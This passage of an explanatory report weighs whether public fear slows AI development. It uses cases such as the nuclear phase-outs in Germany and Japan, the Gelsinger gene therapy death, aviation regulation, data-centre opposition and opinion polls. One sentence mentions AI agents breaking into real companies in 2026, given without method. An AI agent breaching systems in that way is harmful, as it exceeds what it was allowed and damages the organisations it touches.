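| Investment | Nothing visible | Correlation only: spending rose while people worried |
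| Users' reluctance | Mostly beneficial tools | A few experiments, and correlations between countries |
| Researchers' choices | Unclear | Surveys of attitudes, which do not measure what scientists did |

### Nuclear power after its accidents

Nuclear power is the usual example of a useful technology that fear held back. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the years before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. After the disaster, the average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on the controls for other trends. The fall was larger, at 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year, in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985.

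Makarin and his colleagues think fossil fuel interests took advantage of public fear of nuclear power. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted for nuclear power less often than other members, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues. Public fear may therefore have its greatest effect when an organised group stands to gain from it.

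The economists estimate that the missing reactors led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because power stations burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. They warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not put a value on the avoided meltdowns. They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors had more accidents, so fear of nuclear power may have made the remaining plants more dangerous.

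The timing is a problem for this account, at least in the United States. American orders for new reactors fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. By then a plant took about 12 years to build, so one ordered in 1973 would have opened around 1985. The number of working reactors would have stopped growing in the late 1980s even if Chernobyl had not happened. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled.

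Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of American nuclear power, and that the country could otherwise have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. Blaming the accident for the halt is hard to reconcile with the collapse in reactor orders before it. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats Chernobyl as only one of several causes of the industry's decline, which fits the dates better.

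Fear might also have raised the cost of nuclear plants before any accident. Part of the increase came from stricter regulation, and regulators sometimes changed the requirements during construction. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. These states may differ in other ways, such as wages, but the correlation suggests that local opposition can make a technology too expensive without winning a ban.

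Nuclear plants that governments closed early provide better evidence than plants that nobody built, because the closed plants would almost certainly have kept running. Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly records to predict how each German power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity filled most of the gap, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported that an earlier version of the paper put the cost at $12.2 billion and the deaths at 1,100 a year, so the size of the loss is less certain than the fact that there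 was one.

Germany's closure of eight nuclear reactors looks like a mistake, based on a rough calculation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years and had two accidents of the most severe grade. At that rate, the eight reactors would have had about a 0.11% chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the average loss would be about €0.55 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of the closure's cost.

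Yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant.

Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi concluded that people therefore used less heating and more of them died in very cold weather. The first version of the paper estimated 1,280 additional deaths over four years in cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total would be about 4,600. Radiation from the accident is projected to eventually cause about 130 deaths, and the evacuation killed an estimated 1,232 people.

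The comparison with AI is closest for tools already in use. A hospital that switched off an effective heart-monitoring program because of frightening headlines would be making Germany's mistake, since its patients would go back to worse monitoring. The comparison is much weaker for superintelligence, because economists can count the deaths from coal smoke and study decades of reactor accidents but have no such record for superintelligent systems.

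### Gene therapy and air travel

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a rare liver disease that he controlled with medicine and diet. Doctors gave him a modified virus that carried a working copy of the faulty gene, and four days later he died of a severe immune reaction. Investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. The scientist who led the institute running the trial had a stake in a company that could profit from the work.

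American regulators suspended the institute's trials. Worldwide, the number of new gene therapy trials fell by roughly a fifth in 2000 and took until about 2006 to recover. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, when it approved a treatment for a rare form of blindness.

Fear explains only part of the 18 years. Investors were abandoning biotechnology companies generally after 2000, and the treatments also had real dangers. A few years after Gelsinger's death, children in a French trial developed leukaemia because their therapy had switched on a gene that promotes cancer. Later treatments worked partly because scientists had found safer viruses, some in the laboratory of the researcher who had led the Pennsylvania institute. Gelsinger's death set the field back, but faster work would not have produced a good treatment in 2001.

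Air travel grew under some of the strictest safety rules in any industry. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has calculated that the chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 13.7 million over roughly the same period. At the old rate, almost 13,000 passengers would have died in 2019, and so many people probably would not have kept buying tickets.

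That does not prove the rules caused the growth. Aeroplanes also became cheaper, people became richer, and better engines would have made flying safer under almost any law. But the industry's leaders lobbied for the first American air safety law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because they believed that without one, fear would keep the public from flying in large numbers.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that pressure weakens. American regulators had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, partly because of new flight-control software that many pilots knew nothing about. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, far longer than a thorough check of the software would have taken.

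A simple rule captures the choice for a developer that cares only about speed. Suppose a precaution takes d years and lowers the chance of a serious accident by p, and that such an accident would set the technology back by D years. On average, the precaution saves time when

p × D > d

If an accident would delay beneficial systems by ten years, a precaution that delays them by one year is worth taking when it lowers the chance of an accident by more than ten percentage points. If it lowers the chance by only two points, it prevents about ten weeks of delay on average and adds a year. This calculation leaves out the people the accident would hurt, and protecting them is usually the better reason for the precaution.

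Both comparisons hold best for AI in medicine and transport, where one scandal could turn patients or passengers against a whole class of tools. They fit general agents less well, since development continued after AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. Nobody died in those incidents, and large companies had committed far more money to AI than anyone had to gene therapy in 1999. A more serious accident might provoke a stronger reaction, but the lessons of gene therapy and aviation apply only to accidents that humanity survives.

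### Laws

Laws can target particular systems, as several recent American ones do. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, with Anthropic's support, that require developers of advanced models to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Such laws do not cover a hospital's program for reading scans, and a large developer can write a report quickly. They probably slow both beneficial and dangerous systems very little.

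Amodei wants binding tests for the most capable AI models, but for medicines and other products that AI helps create, he worries more that regulators will be too slow than that they will miss a danger. Slow approval can delay the benefits of AI even when nobody is afraid of AI itself.

Broader rules are more likely to affect useful tools. The European Union's AI Act puts many medical AI systems in its high-risk category, which requires additional documentation and human oversight. These requirements may prevent another failure like that of the sepsis program that missed most cases, but small companies will find it harder than large ones to pay for the paperwork.

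In a rare outright ban, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023 over privacy and the lack of age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. When they studied more programmers, the results were mixed, and some less experienced programmers did better without the chatbot. The ban was too short to reveal much about medicine or science.

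Public worry also influences American law less than the polls might suggest. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But President Trump has resisted the slowdown that some AI company leaders want, because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Fear of a rival's AI can therefore speed up development, even when fear of AI itself creates pressure to slow down.

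### Local opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres has had the most visible effect. In the first three months of 2026, it blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Politicians proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and a ban in Maine failed by a single vote in its House of Representatives. In the following three months, opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion. These were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

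These totals exaggerate the loss of computing power, because a project that starts a few months late counts the same as one that never starts, and a developer who loses one site may build on another. Data Center Watch also belongs to an AI intelligence company that sells detailed versions of its reports. But with 843 opposition groups across 49 states, the movement is almost certainly large.

Most of these people object to the electricity, water and land that data centres need, and do not seem to be trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. In a Politico poll, 37% of Americans said they would support a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and 12% if it added $50 (RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). Asked about their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts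 and 21% job losses.

Amodei thinks this hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. The poll supports him only partly, because a drop of 14 percentage points over five dollars suggests that many people do not want to pay for someone else's computers. Anthropic has promised to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause, which would be a good test of his view. If opposition persists where bills do not rise, Amodei is probably right.

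Data centres run both beneficial and dangerous systems, so blocking one can slow both. In theory, a shortage of computing power should slow the largest general models most, because narrow systems need much less. AlphaFold's main training run took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, far less computing power than a leading language model needs. But companies may give scarce computing power to the customers who pay most, and a university laboratory working on malaria is unlikely to be one of them, so opposition to data centres could slow scientific work before it slows the largest models.

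### Investors and users

Investment in AI has kept growing despite fears about the technology. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, roughly a quarter more than the year before. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $600 billion that year, mainly on data centres and the machines inside them. Investment might have grown even faster without this fear, so these figures cannot rule out an effect, but they do show that any effect is small compared with that of the expected profits. Warnings that AI could threaten humanity may even attract some investors, because they imply that the technology is very powerful.

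Users can slow the spread of a beneficial tool by refusing to use it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people make a real choice. In one, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when they expected a doctor to do it, but only 26% when they expected a computer. In related experiments, people resisted medical AI mainly because they thought a machine would overlook what was special about them. A program that visibly took account of a patient's history might reduce that resistance, but reassurance about rogue superintelligence would not.

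Fear can also push people towards a more dangerous option. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. A patient who rejects an AI program's diagnosis and waits months for a specialist may be making the same mistake if the program is accurate.

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) found that most non-users are not interested in chatbots and have no plans to start using them soon. In figures from the Pew Research Center (2026), 83% of non-users cited lack of interest and 79% cited concern about what would happen to their personal information. Fears about privacy do keep some people away, but someone who never uses a chatbot may lose very little.

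AI use has kept rising despite such concerns. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported that use was increasing while opinions of AI worsened. In Pew's survey, people under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

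The AI Policy Institute's survey asked voters whether they were more concerned or excited about AI, and older people appeared more worried. Both results can be right, since young people may find AI exciting today and still expect it to take their jobs. This mix of attitudes makes "fear of AI" a poor predictor of what anyone will do.

Comparisons between countries seem to show a stronger link between trust and use. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly. In advanced economies, 39% were willing to trust it and 58% used it regularly.

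More trust may lead to more use, but people may also come to trust AI because they use it. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, better-educated city dwellers, who would be more likely to use AI anyway. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, a chatbot may be the best help available, which could raise both trust and use. The survey data are not enough to separate these explanations. American use has risen without any rise in approval, which is evidence that trust is not essential for use.

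### Scientists who stay away

Fear may also influence what researchers work on. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern about the everyday use of generative AI outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. They worry that scientists who see AI as a lost cause will not help shape it.

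If that happened, the people most alert to the dangers would leave the work to those least concerned. A public health researcher who refused to work with AI might slow the development of a useful tool while companies kept building general agents. But the survey measured only attitudes, and biologists have since widely adopted language models, so there is little sign of a boycott in that field.

Fear has also drawn people into AI. Some researchers have moved from making AI more capable to studying how to control it, which may slow dangerous systems or make them safer. Others built the technology themselves. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about what would happen if a single company controlled advanced AI, and in 2021 a group who wanted more attention to safety left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Both now build some of the most capable models. In their case, fear of AI almost certainly sped up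 the development of general systems, which have both beneficial and dangerous uses.

### Campaigns to change people's minds

Several organisations are spending large sums to influence how Americans see AI. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 and raised more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A related group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign about the technology's benefits. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

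All these donors have a financial interest in AI. That does not make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to ask what a campaign would change if it succeeded. An advertisement that persuaded patients to accept a well-tested AI tool for reading medical scans would speed up the adoption of a beneficial system. An advertisement that persuaded voters to oppose safety tests for general models would mainly remove pressure on developers, even if it used the scan tool as its example.

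So far there is no sign that such campaigns have made Americans much less worried. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey and AP-NORC's in September. The surveys offered slightly different answer choices, so a small change could easily go unnoticed, but a large fall in concern would probably have shown up.

Messages about AI's dangers change what people think, at least briefly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about the threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

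These results count against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from more immediate problems. They are much weaker evidence about whether fear slows development, because the experiments measured opinions just after people read headlines. Nobody followed the participants to see whether they later refused a medical test or voted for a different candidate.

Research on health warnings gives some idea of when fear changes behaviour. In a 2015 review of experiments with about 27,000 people in total, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a modest effect on average, and a larger one when they also told people what they could do about the danger. Smokers can throw away their cigarettes, but most people have no comparable way to make AI safer, so similar warnings about AI may produce more helplessness than action.

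### Does alarm help or backfire?

Diamandis makes the case against fear most forcefully. In Metatrends he argues that people who worry about AI concentrate on harms that might happen, while billions of people without it already live in "a guaranteed present catastrophe". Besides health care, he points to education, where about 273 million children and young people are out of school, and he thinks AI tutors could help where no human teacher is available. He also links fear of AI to violence, including a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, though he accepts that peaceful protest is legitimate.

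A reader of the newsletter agreed and added that people fear a death they can picture more than one that appears only in statistics. Deschenes suspects much the same mistake in Germany. Another reader replied that AI leaders had caused the backlash by announcing that most people would soon lose their jobs, while offering no plan to support them. Telling people about better eye scans would not address their worry about losing their jobs.

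Diamandis is right that fear can kill people, as the nuclear phase-outs in Germany and Japan show. But he has not shown that fear keeps AI from the people he describes. A child in a village without electricity or an internet connection could not use an AI tutor even if nobody feared AI. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in rich countries did, so removing fear in California would do little to help a student in Bangladesh.

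Amodei thinks exaggerated alarm has harmed the cause of AI safety. He writes that some of the least sensible people dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a divisive political issue, just as the technology was becoming more dangerous. He objects to how some people raise the alarm, but he still wants to "jolt people awake".

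Other events could also explain the change in politics. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a promise to remove restrictions on AI, and in the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Companies were also spending more on lobbying. The public has not become as divided as Amodei feared. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Any backlash against safety seems to have happened mainly among politicians and investors. His theory may still be right about them, but he presents no evidence that separates the effect of alarm from the effects of Trump's return, DeepSeek's model and lobbying.

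A third view is that fear is useful when it is well founded. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people often recognise what they value only when they imagine losing it. He thought they should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one when a technology could end humanity. This rule is sensible for irreversible dangers, but applying it to every danger would support closing Germany's reactors while ignoring the deaths from coal.

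Openness can help people tell well-founded fear from exaggeration. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the public came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and too few people making decisions. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government waited 36 hours to tell local residents. A developer that hid an AI accident might keep people calm for a while, but it would give them good reason to distrust later assurances, including true ones about useful tools. In Pew's survey, about six in ten Americans already lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly.

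Fear led to a good result in the case of the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and people feared more skin cancer. Two years later, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused the damage, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Those chemicals have almost disappeared, and people still have refrigerators because chemists found substitutes. AI developers do not yet have an equally good substitute for a general agent. The chemical companies also had the advantage of knowing exactly which molecules they had to replace.
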